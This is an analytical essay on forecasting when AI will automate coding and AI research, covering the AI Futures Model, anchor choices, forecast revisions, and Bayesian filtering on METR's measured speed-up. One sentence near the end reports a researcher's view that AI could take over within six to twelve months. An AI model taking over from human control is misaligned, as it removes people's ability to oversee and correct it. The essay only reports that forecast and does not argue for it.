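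Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, T. In Lifland's December estimates, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and T is the average taste of all remaining researchers, human and AI. The first gains are small because AI starts by replacing the worst researchers. A commenter questioned how far the formula holds, since it implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would find research ideas about 50 times as good.

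Research effort then raises software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = T × X ÷ S^β

The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of S doubles the effort needed to keep S growing at the same rate. If research effort has been growing steadily and AI suddenly doubles it for good, the growth rate of S doubles at first, then gradually returns to its old value, and S ends up twice as high as it would have been. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, the same doubling of effort would have doubled the growth rate permanently.

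Finally,

effective compute = training compute × S

Higher effective compute automates more coding and improves AI's research taste, which raises research effort again. Until August 2026, the model applied each software improvement immediately. It now simulates the training run a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

The model splits the company's compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and coding AIs. When a commenter asked why the company wouldn't choose the best split, Halstead, one of the modelers, answered that "best" is hard to define. A company that wanted to maximize its effective compute by the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments at first and then switch entirely to training, which seemed unnatural.

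### How present-day values enter

The program calibrates each draw by solving for an automation curve that exactly reproduces the draw's estimate of today's coding uplift. The quality of the forecast therefore depends heavily on these estimates.

The program also has to convert trends over time into trends over effective compute. METR's time horizons, for example, come with the release dates of AI systems, but the model requires the amount of effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon. Halstead explained that the program first simulates a history in which people do all the research, then pairs the effective compute at each date in that history with the horizon at the same date.

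This worked as long as AI contributed little to research. Suppose effective compute would grow by 1 OOM per year with human research alone, but AI has raised that to 1.2. If horizons double three times a year, a history that counts only human research gives three doublings per OOM, but the true figure is 2.5. With ten doublings left before AC, the program would calculate that 3.3 more OOMs were needed instead of 4. At 1.2 OOMs per year, its forecast for AC would be almost seven months too early. Lifland and colleagues corrected this in August because they thought AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

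They also began to display the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by default instead of effective compute. In August the program matched the current level of effective compute to an ECI of 161, and its current growth rate to 15 ECI points per year. Under this conversion, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds the same number of points. The ECI is easier to compare with published results, but it adds no evidence to the simulation unless someone uses it to set a parameter.

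Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate horizons over calendar time. One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argued that a straight line over time had predicted progress in computer chips better than a fit to cumulative investment. Kokotajlo replied that if a huge change in investment would break such a trend, a moderate change should bend it. Another commenter cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which trends in cumulative production did only slightly better than trends over time. The choice hardly matters while compute grows steadily, but it will matter if compute growth slows before AC arrives, as the modelers expect.

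### Three ways to set the level for AC

The modelers use the term "anchor" for a trend they use to set the effective compute needed for AC. The original model had only one anchor, METR's time horizon. In August they added coding uplift and revenue.

With the time horizon anchor, the forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would have and extrapolates METR's trend to that length. The choice is very uncertain. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median requirement was a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, while Lifland's was about 130 years. These are 5.4 doublings apart, or about two and a half years at the 5.5-month doubling time both then used. Kokotajlo considered 130 years complete overkill, but one commenter defended it as an allowance for the tacit knowledge that real jobs require and test tasks leave out. People also disagree about whether each doubling will come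 faster than the last, which can change the date by many years.

With the uplift anchor, the forecaster enters today's uplift and how quickly it is growing, and the program finds an automation curve that fits both. The program then calculates the effective compute at which AI alone would be as productive as the human coders, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess the level for AC separately. The curve is logistic, so with a ceiling of 100% it would approach full automation but never reach it. The modelers set the ceiling above 100% because they expect AI to be able to do every coding task eventually.

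For the revenue anchor, the modelers fitted an exponential curve to the leading AI company's annualised revenue as a function of ECI. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. At 15 points a year, that is tenfold growth a year, which matches Anthropic's recent record. The modelers expect a slowdown, so they use a current growth rate of 5 to 7 times a year, which means a tenfold increase takes about 18 to 21 points. The forecaster still has to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

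Each of the three modelers weights the three anchors and gives uplift the most weight. Lifland and colleagues favor uplift because the uplift that corresponds to AC is less uncertain than the corresponding horizon or revenue, and because uplift minus one grows more nearly exponentially with effective compute than the time horizon does. However, time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and both measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

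The second reason is persuasive, because the forecast then depends less on an arbitrary choice of curve. But the poor quality of the uplift data is a serious drawback. The model assumes a fixed set of coding tasks, while companies also use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. A commenter reported an estimate that AI was already writing more than 70% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, most of it low-value. Such code can make measured uplift look high without speeding up research by the same amount.

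The overall forecast is a mixture of the three versions of the model. Suppose a forecaster gives uplift a weight of 50% and the other two anchors 25% each. If the chance of AC by the end of 2028 is 60% with uplift, 40% with the time horizon and 50% with revenue, the mixture gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.25 × 50%, or 52.5%. A mixture treats the anchors as alternative accounts of the same future, so agreement between them doesn't by itself make the forecast more certain, whereas multiplying likelihoods from independent measurements would.

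All three anchors gave similar dates in August. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the parameters without working out the results, and he narrowed his forecast slightly. The agreement is only weak evidence for those dates, because the anchors share the same compute and staff projections and the same research equations, and all the guesses are based on one person's intuitions. The modelers acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland did see the output of a simpler uplift model before setting his uplift values.

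### A forecast from three numbers

That simpler model only extrapolates the exponential growth of uplift minus one. An uplift of 1 would mean that AI isn't helping at all. The wait is

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's August medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

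The next table changes one value at a time. The first alternative uplift is Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour as a whole, and the second comes from Anthropic's April staff survey. After a correction, the staff surveys imply the shorter doubling time. The uplift of 32 is the full model's median at AC.

| Values | Doublings | Months from mid-August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
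| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.7 | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the threshold by more than half delays AC by only four months, which supports the modelers' claim that the threshold matters less here than it does for time horizons. Kokotajlo set the threshold below the full model's 32 because companies can also use AI on coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people, a use the full model leaves out.

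The doubling time has weaker support than the threshold. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. Uplift minus one therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was well above the long-term trend in ability. Lifland and colleagues therefore treated it as if it had come out when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly.

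The modelers suspect that staff exaggerate, but exaggerating the gain by a constant factor wouldn't affect the doubling time. If people always report twice the true gain, 0.25 and 3 are both double the true values, but their ratio is correct. The growth rate is still imprecise because it rests on only two figures, which come from different kinds of samples. The first is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. If heavy users gain more than their colleagues, the first figure is too high for the staff as a whole, and true growth was faster than the two figures imply.

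For Kokotajlo, the full model puts AC about five months earlier than the simple model does. In the full model, uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially while AC is far away, then grows faster as AI automates the last tasks. The growth rate of effective compute also changes over time, because AI speeds up research while growth in compute and staff slows.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model in a different way. It uses deliberately conservative assumptions and current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. That milestone differs from AC, so the dates don't directly conflict, but the gap suggests how much the earlier forecasts rely on assumptions that METR chose to avoid.

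### What moved the forecasts

The next table gives the forecasters' personal medians for full automation of coding, including any adjustments they made to the model's output. The April 2025 dates are for a superhuman coder, a somewhat harder milestone than AC.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 | Model change, plus adjustments by hand |
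| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | New data, plus a hand revision by Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Model change and small hand revisions |

The December rewrite moved the model's predicted date for full coding automation three to five years later, but very little of that shift was a response to new data. With Lifland's parameters, the date moved five years, and only about 0.6 years of that came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

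Lifland's personal forecast moved by only about two and a half years, partly because he had never fully trusted the old model. Its two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he had forecast 2030 to allow for mistakes and missing factors. The later discovery of mistakes in the model supports his choice of a later date.

Publication dates can also mislead readers about when people changed their minds. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces median forecasts for when AI will match top experts in nearly all cognitive work. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, when he discussed timelines with Greenblatt, and to 2030 in November, when he wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. By January 2026 it was December 2030, so most of the change came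 before the new model's release.

Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down. It moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. These revisions came mostly from changes to the model, though the July one also reflected some data.

Several newspapers greatly overstated how much later the December forecasts were than the earlier ones. They compared the new medians with 2027, which had been the group's most likely single year. When a distribution has a long tail, its median can be years later than its most likely year. Some newspapers also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site was using Lifland's parameters. Forecasts are comparable only when they give the same person's estimate of the same statistic for the same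 milestone.

The move in April 2026 was based more on data. AI Futures Project cited new measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that began in 2024. METR had also revised its set of tasks, and time horizons grew faster on the new set. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

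Assuming a constant doubling time gives a rough estimate of how much each of Kokotajlo's revisions mattered. Ten remaining doublings would take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at the new one. Reducing the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which shortens the wait to 34 months. The faster trend therefore accounts for 15 of the 21 months saved, and the lower requirement for 6. If the requirement is lowered first, the trend accounts for 12 months and the requirement for 9, so no single division between data and judgement is correct. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount without any reported cut in his requirement, which suggests that the new horizon data caused most of the change.

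Opus 4.6 influenced both revisions. Its measured horizon affected the trend, and its usefulness affected the requirement. These can be separate pieces of evidence, because an AI system that is surprisingly useful for its horizon suggests that AC needs a shorter horizon than people thought. But a forecaster who was impressed mainly by the system's high score would count that score twice.

In August the medians moved earlier by roughly half a year, and Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as not having changed much. Halstead joined with a first median of January 2029. The distributions remained wide, especially on the late side:

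| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The August dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The group's earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, though some of the forecasters had been assuming none. A small part of any change since December could therefore come from this difference in assumptions.

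### Scaling the AI 2027 scenario

The group also forecasts AC without running thousands of simulations. *AI 2027* contains dated predictions for benchmarks, revenue, compute and other quantities, so anyone can check how quickly reality is moving through the scenario. If progress has been a certain fraction of the predicted pace, the forecaster stretches the rest of the scenario to match:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) ÷ pace

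In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario was published 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months of progress would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), which puts full coding automation in late 2027. The same calculation puts superintelligence in mid-2029.

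The 65% combines very uneven results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Progress in 80% time horizons was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because the group's original published curve contained an error. The aggregate also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gave between 58% and 66%, while treating each separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

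In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90%, which corresponds to full coding automation between about March and October 2027. It had more data by then, but it had also stopped counting some older predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The SWE-bench prediction was one of the worst misses among them, so dropping it alone would have raised the average.

Stretching a scenario assumes that whatever slowed the first part will slow the rest in proportion. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not fully accept this, because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. Adjusting for that with the AI Futures Model moved the period from full coding automation to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This correction makes the method depend on the model, and even the uncorrected version shares two of the model's anchors, time horizons and revenue. Kokotajlo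 gave the method little weight in August. A pace of 75% pointed to mid-2027, but he moved his AC median only one month earlier.

### Halstead's reweighting

With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because AI's judgement and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and hold back automation.

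He could have kept the model's forecast for later milestones and simply moved AC. But an early AC tends to go with a fast takeoff in this model, so a different AC forecast should also change the wait that follows. To keep that connection, he weighted every draw so that the AC dates matched his own distribution:

weight = his probability for the draw's period ÷ the model's probability for that period

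Taking "nearly 90%" as 90% and using only three periods gives these weights:

| AC arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight of each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 2035 or later, or never | 10% | 20% | 2.00 |

Suppose TED-AI, or AI that matches top experts, arrives before 2032 in 80% of the draws from the first period, 30% of those from the second and none from the third. The adjustment lowers the probability of TED-AI before 2032 from 62% to 54%, although Halstead gave no separate opinion about that date. It reduces precision only slightly, because the effective sample size is still about 90% of the number of draws.

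The arithmetic is the same as for any other reweighting, but the weights come from Halstead's judgement rather than the likelihood of an observation. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey, who proposed it for cases where experience changes someone's probabilities without making anything certain. In November, Lifland and colleagues instead filtered the model's draws by comparing them with a measured speed-up.

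Jeffrey conditioning leaves the proportions within each period unchanged, which is right only if the reasons for changing the AC forecast have no further bearing on takeoff. Halstead's worry about alignment might not meet this condition, since poor alignment could slow research after AC as well as before it, even in draws where AC arrives early.

He also changed the takeoffs directly. Automating chip research and production should make very long takeoffs unlikely, but the model leaves it out. He therefore capped each draw's time from AC to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. This gives a seven-year takeoff a 50% chance of being shortened. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each draw a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff of six months. Neither limit comes from a measurement, but he published both, so a critic can change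 them and recalculate the result.

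## Filtering the AI Futures Model on a measured speed-up

In August, Halstead reweighted the AI Futures Model's draws to match his own opinion about when AI would automate coding. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues published an analysis that used a measurement from that study instead. It is the clearest example of conditioning a timeline model on an observation. The analysis did not change the model or its parameter distributions, and kept only the draws with an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 that month. In those draws, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is February 2027.

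That is nearly two years before Kokotajlo's August median, which was the earliest in the group. The authors wrote quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

### Which draws survive

With Kokotajlo's August parameters, fewer than 400 of 10,000 draws reached a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, and the other forecasters' parameters would produce even fewer. A few hundred draws are enough to estimate a median.

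The filter's tolerance matters more than the number of draws it accepts. This far into the tail, slightly lower values are much more common than slightly higher ones, so most of the accepted draws lie near the bottom of the accepted range. If the number of draws above a given speed-up halves with every additional 0.1, a filter from 1.5 to 1.9 accepts draws with a median of about 1.6, and 80% of them are below the midpoint of 1.7. The median is 1.69 for a filter from 1.65 to 1.75, and 1.8 for one that accepts everything above 1.7. Reproducing the February date therefore requires matching the tolerance as well as the parameters.

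The simulations that pass the filter also have unusually capable AI. Lifland and colleagues report that in the median case, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. At that level, AI in the model replaces the half of the research staff with worse taste.

This picture fits poorly with METR's findings that AI could not yet design useful evaluations or contribute much on its own to the most important parts of model training. Neither finding measures research taste directly, since an AI might rank proposed experiments well without being able to run a project. Still, the mismatch suggests that some of the draws that pass the filter match Anthropic's speed for the wrong reasons.

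### Ahead of *AI 2027* and behind it

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the forecasters also used the model to reproduce the rough trend of their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and found that the scenario reached a speed-up of 1.7 in about April 2027. If METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

The 1.7 refers to overall progress. *AI 2027* describes a fictional company that, with AI's help, makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. That is a speed-up of 1.5 in algorithms alone. If algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress is only 1.25 times as fast.

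Three months earlier, the group had estimated that real-world progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the progress the scenario placed in April 2027 would arrive between June 2027 and February 2028. METR's figure arrived eight to fifteen months before that. The August estimate came from benchmarks, revenue and similar quantities, so both results could be correct if AI becomes useful to researchers at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed. Alternatively, 1.7 could be too high.

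### What a second date adds

One measurement in November shows the speed of progress but not its acceleration. Lifland and colleagues therefore ran a second filter that also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and the forecast dates became later.

The reason is easiest to see in the excess, meaning the speed-up minus one. An excess of 0.2 in May and 0.7 in November is a 3.5-fold increase in six months. A draw that had only reached 1.1 by May needs a sevenfold increase to arrive at the same place in November. Such a draw passes the first filter, and because its excess is growing faster, it leaves the slower draw behind soon afterwards. The following table assumes that the excess keeps growing exponentially, which is simpler than the model's own equations:

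| Speed-up in May 2026 | Growth of the excess by November | Doubling time | Speed-up reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7-fold | 2.1 months | March 2027 |
| 1.2 | 3.5-fold | 3.3 months | June 2027 |
| 1.3 | 2.3-fold | 4.9 months | September 2027 |

Most draws that matched only the November figure were growing faster than the second row. The May condition removes those draws.

The second condition is fragile. In the table, a change of 0.1 in the May figure moves the last column by about three months, and nobody has measured AI's contribution in a single month that precisely. A forecaster who uses both dates should give each its own error and allow for correlation between the errors. If METR's method overstates AI's share, it probably does so in both May and November. An error changes the growth rate unless it scales both excesses by the same factor.

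### Simpler routes to a date

Lifland and colleagues also forecast SAR in five simpler ways:

| Method | SAR arrives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 | February 2027 | The speed-up is exactly as estimated, and the model's equations hold |
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | AI keeps improving at its recent pace |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each point adds a growing amount of uplift |
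| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation as they have recently |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Better software alone can keep accelerating AI progress |
| Staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Reported uplift keeps growing exponentially |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the full model. It starts from AI's current taste and assumes that taste keeps improving at its recent rate. Its two dates come from running the calculation with and without uncertainty about the parameters.

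The filtered model gives an earlier date than this because the runs that survive the filter usually start with better taste, and because AI keeps speeding up research in those runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI needs to gain 3 units of taste from September 2026 and gains 0.3 a month. It gets there in ten months, in July 2027. If it starts one unit higher, it needs less than seven months. If its average pace also rises to 0.4, it needs five months, and SAR arrives in February 2027.

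The ECI method starts from the observation that AI's contribution to software research must recently have grown by a larger factor for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff is accurate, extending this trend gives a date of December 2027. The July date comes from assuming that AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, which puts the whole speed-up in the last twelve months and makes the trend steeper.

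Davidson's toy model is more conditional than the others. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. SAR would have to come first, so in that case it would arrive in 2027. The model gives no date if shortages of computing power stop this self-improvement.

The latest date comes from the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report. According to the paper, this estimate could be wrong in either direction. The assumed exponential growth may be too slow, partly because it leaves out the effect of automation on later progress, but the staff may be exaggerating how much AI helps them.

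Five of the six methods put SAR in 2027, but they share much of their evidence. Nearly all of that evidence concerns one company, and more than one method uses reports from the company's own staff. Some outside agreement has the same limitation. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd, also based on Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

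### Why February is not the group's forecast

All the authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's report was the largest single influence on this view and on their 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, but the authors did not simply adopt the filtered model's output.

They used the filtered draws more narrowly, to estimate how automation changes the pace of progress, which a straight-line extrapolation can't do. This let them forecast beyond SAR. The draws also helped them judge which parameter values were plausible in the simple research taste method.

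There are good reasons not to use the February date as it stands. The other methods and the second filter all give later dates. The authors also suspected a flaw in the model because it had given the observation such a low probability, though they could not settle on an explanation. Filtering keeps the model's equations, so if those are wrong, the histories that remain are also wrong, even though they have the right speed in November.

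The filter also assumes the 1.7 figure is correct. As 凤凰网 reports, the group itself pointed out that a published curve supports the ratio of 1.9, while the public evidence for AI's 80% share, and so for the 1.7, is much weaker.

### Allowing for error in the speed-up

To see how much this matters, suppose that only three speed-ups are possible in November 2026, with prior probabilities of 0.70 for 1.1, 0.26 for 1.3 and 0.04 for 1.7. The first two probabilities are invented, and the last roughly follows Kokotajlo's August forecast. The lower speed-ups are plausible. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

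The measurement is 1.7, with a log-normal error of 0.25. Its 95% range runs from about 1.0 to 2.8, a little wider at the bottom than the range from 1.3 to 3 that would not have surprised METR for the total speed-up. Bayes' rule gives:

| Speed-up | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Exact filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.154 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.146 | 0.43 | 0 |
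| 1.7 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.12 | 1 |

The probability of 1.7 triples to only 12%, whereas an exact filter raises it to 100%. The measurement favours 1.7 over 1.1 by about 4.5 to one, but the prior favoured 1.1 by more than 17 to one, so the slower history is still more probable.

To see what this does to arrival dates, suppose that the chance of SAR by the end of February 2027 is 50% if the speed-up is 1.7, 5% if it is 1.3 and zero if it is 1.1. The first figure matches the filtered median, and the others are invented. With the noisy measurement, the overall chance is

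0.12 × 50% + 0.43 × 5% + 0.45 × 0 = 8%

Suppose the three chances for the end of 2027 are 85%, 40% and 10%. The forecast is then 21% under the prior, 32% after conditioning on the noisy measurement, and 85% under the exact filter. The noisy measurement still raises the forecast by about half, but 53 of the 64 percentage points that the exact filter adds come from ignoring measurement error.

The posterior depends heavily on how wide that error is:

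| Error | 95% range around 1.7 | Posterior for 1.1 | Posterior for 1.3 | Posterior for 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.16 | 1.2 to 2.3 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 to 2.8 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The speed-up of 1.7 reaches even odds only when the error falls to about 0.135. Getting the error that low by averaging would take about four independent measurements as precise as this one, and no such set exists.

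METR disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Even if that evidence was much stronger than what METR could publish, access to it would probably narrow the error, but apparently not enough for a forecaster to ignore the error and use the exact filter.

A better defence is that the prior deserves little trust. The group had never fitted its model to a measured acceleration of overall progress, and its probability of 4% may reflect the model's faults more than the world. If the three speed-ups start out equally likely, the same noisy measurement gives 1.7 a posterior probability of 0.56. A forecaster can reasonably argue this, but doing so replaces the model's prior, and the forecaster then needs a reason to keep trusting what the same model implies about the months after November.

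Keeping only the draws with a speed-up of 1.7 is the right way to estimate when SAR would arrive if AI is now speeding up progress by that much. This conditional estimate is useful, and the model's median is February 2027. Turning it into a forecast requires repeating the calculation for other speed-ups and weighting the resulting distributions by how probable each speed-up is.

### How other forecasters responded

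Several people outside the project shortened their timelines considerably. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She reached this view four days before the filtered forecast appeared. By her naive extrapolation, superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her post thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, so her opinion is not entirely independent of theirs.

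In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly on how soon AI will fully automate AI research, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. In his opinion, a doubling of the pace without a serious shortage of experiment compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but it doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to limit progress later, which he had always found more plausible.

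Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the group's update but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed AI development. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible. The post also covers predictions by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

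Mowshowitz also complained that the large updates came too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. Mowshowitz had already changed his forecast on that evidence, so he revised it only slightly after METR's findings. Under conditioning, a new measurement that largely repeats an old one should have little effect on a forecast. Forecasters who had distrusted the companies' own figures had more reason to update in November, because METR was an outside evaluator. If they made a mistake, it was giving the earlier figures almost no weight.

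The most detailed criticism came from Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli thinks this growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Dividing the measured 1.9 by 1.24 leaves 1.53 for AI and every other cause combined. If the measurement in the three-value example is centred on 1.5 instead of 1.7, the posterior for 1.7 falls from 12% to 6%.

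Part of this extra compute would still be an indirect effect of AI, since AI's help was the reason for buying it. But the AI Futures Model takes its compute projection from the forecaster, so higher researcher productivity in a draw can't lead to more compute. If Tadepalli is right, the filter selects draws in which AI's direct contribution is too large.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps individual researchers as much as they report. In Greenblatt's model, a researcher would have to work seven times as fast for AI to speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.6. Tadepalli calculates that, in that case, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. The figure makes sense if total research speed grows with the square root of headcount, as in the AI Futures Model. A sevenfold speed-up is then worth 49 times as many people, so about 2% of the researchers with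 AI would match all of them without it.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, uplifts of that size speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. This is good evidence against the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift. But AI's total contribution could be larger, because the survey compares frontier AI with GPT-5.2, which was already helping researchers. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than the survey implies.

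He also cites Google DeepMind's recovery. Its newest Gemini models have closed much of the public gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, although its internal models were presumably weaker than theirs. If AI assistance now determined which company advanced fastest, a company that had fallen behind should have struggled to catch up. This is stronger evidence against a runaway lead than against a speed-up of 1.7 at Anthropic, since DeepMind could have caught up through compute or better ideas.

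Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Bayes' rule makes this worry precise, because it requires the average of the possible posteriors before a measurement, weighted by how likely each one is, to equal the prior. In the three-value example, a forecaster who would jump from 21% to 85% on an exact reading of 1.7 should have been ready to drop to 10% on an exact reading of 1.1. It would be inconsistent to treat the high reading as exact if they would have dismissed the low one as noise.

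Another sceptical piece, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), compared forecasts of time horizons with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from ECI scores and METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

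A constant gap would delay reaching a horizon of a given length without changing the horizon's rate of growth. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the delay was getting longer. These data don't contradict METR directly, because AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks well. They count more against extrapolating from today's speed-up to SAR, which must handle long and poorly defined projects without human help.

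## Finding which parameters absorb the evidence

Filtering the AI Futures Model on a speed-up of 1.7 moved the median date by nearly two years because the surviving draws had unusual parameter values, including very good research taste. These shifts in parameter values are worth reporting alongside the new date because some are easier to check than the date itself. Researchers can already test whether AI picks experiments as well as a typical member of staff, whereas nobody can yet observe when a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

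### Comparing each parameter before and after

The comparison needs only the saved parameter values and the weights from conditioning:

1. Take logarithms of parameters that the model multiplies or divides, such as growth rates and compute requirements.
2. Calculate each parameter's variance with the prior weights and again with the posterior weights. With normalised weights w and a weighted mean m, the variance is Σw(x − m)².
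3. Report the variance reduction, which is 1 − posterior variance ÷ prior variance. It is 0 if the spread hasn't changed and 1 if the evidence has determined the parameter exactly.
4. Report how far the median has moved.
5. Calculate the correlation between each pair of parameters with both sets of weights, and plot the pairs whose correlation has changed.

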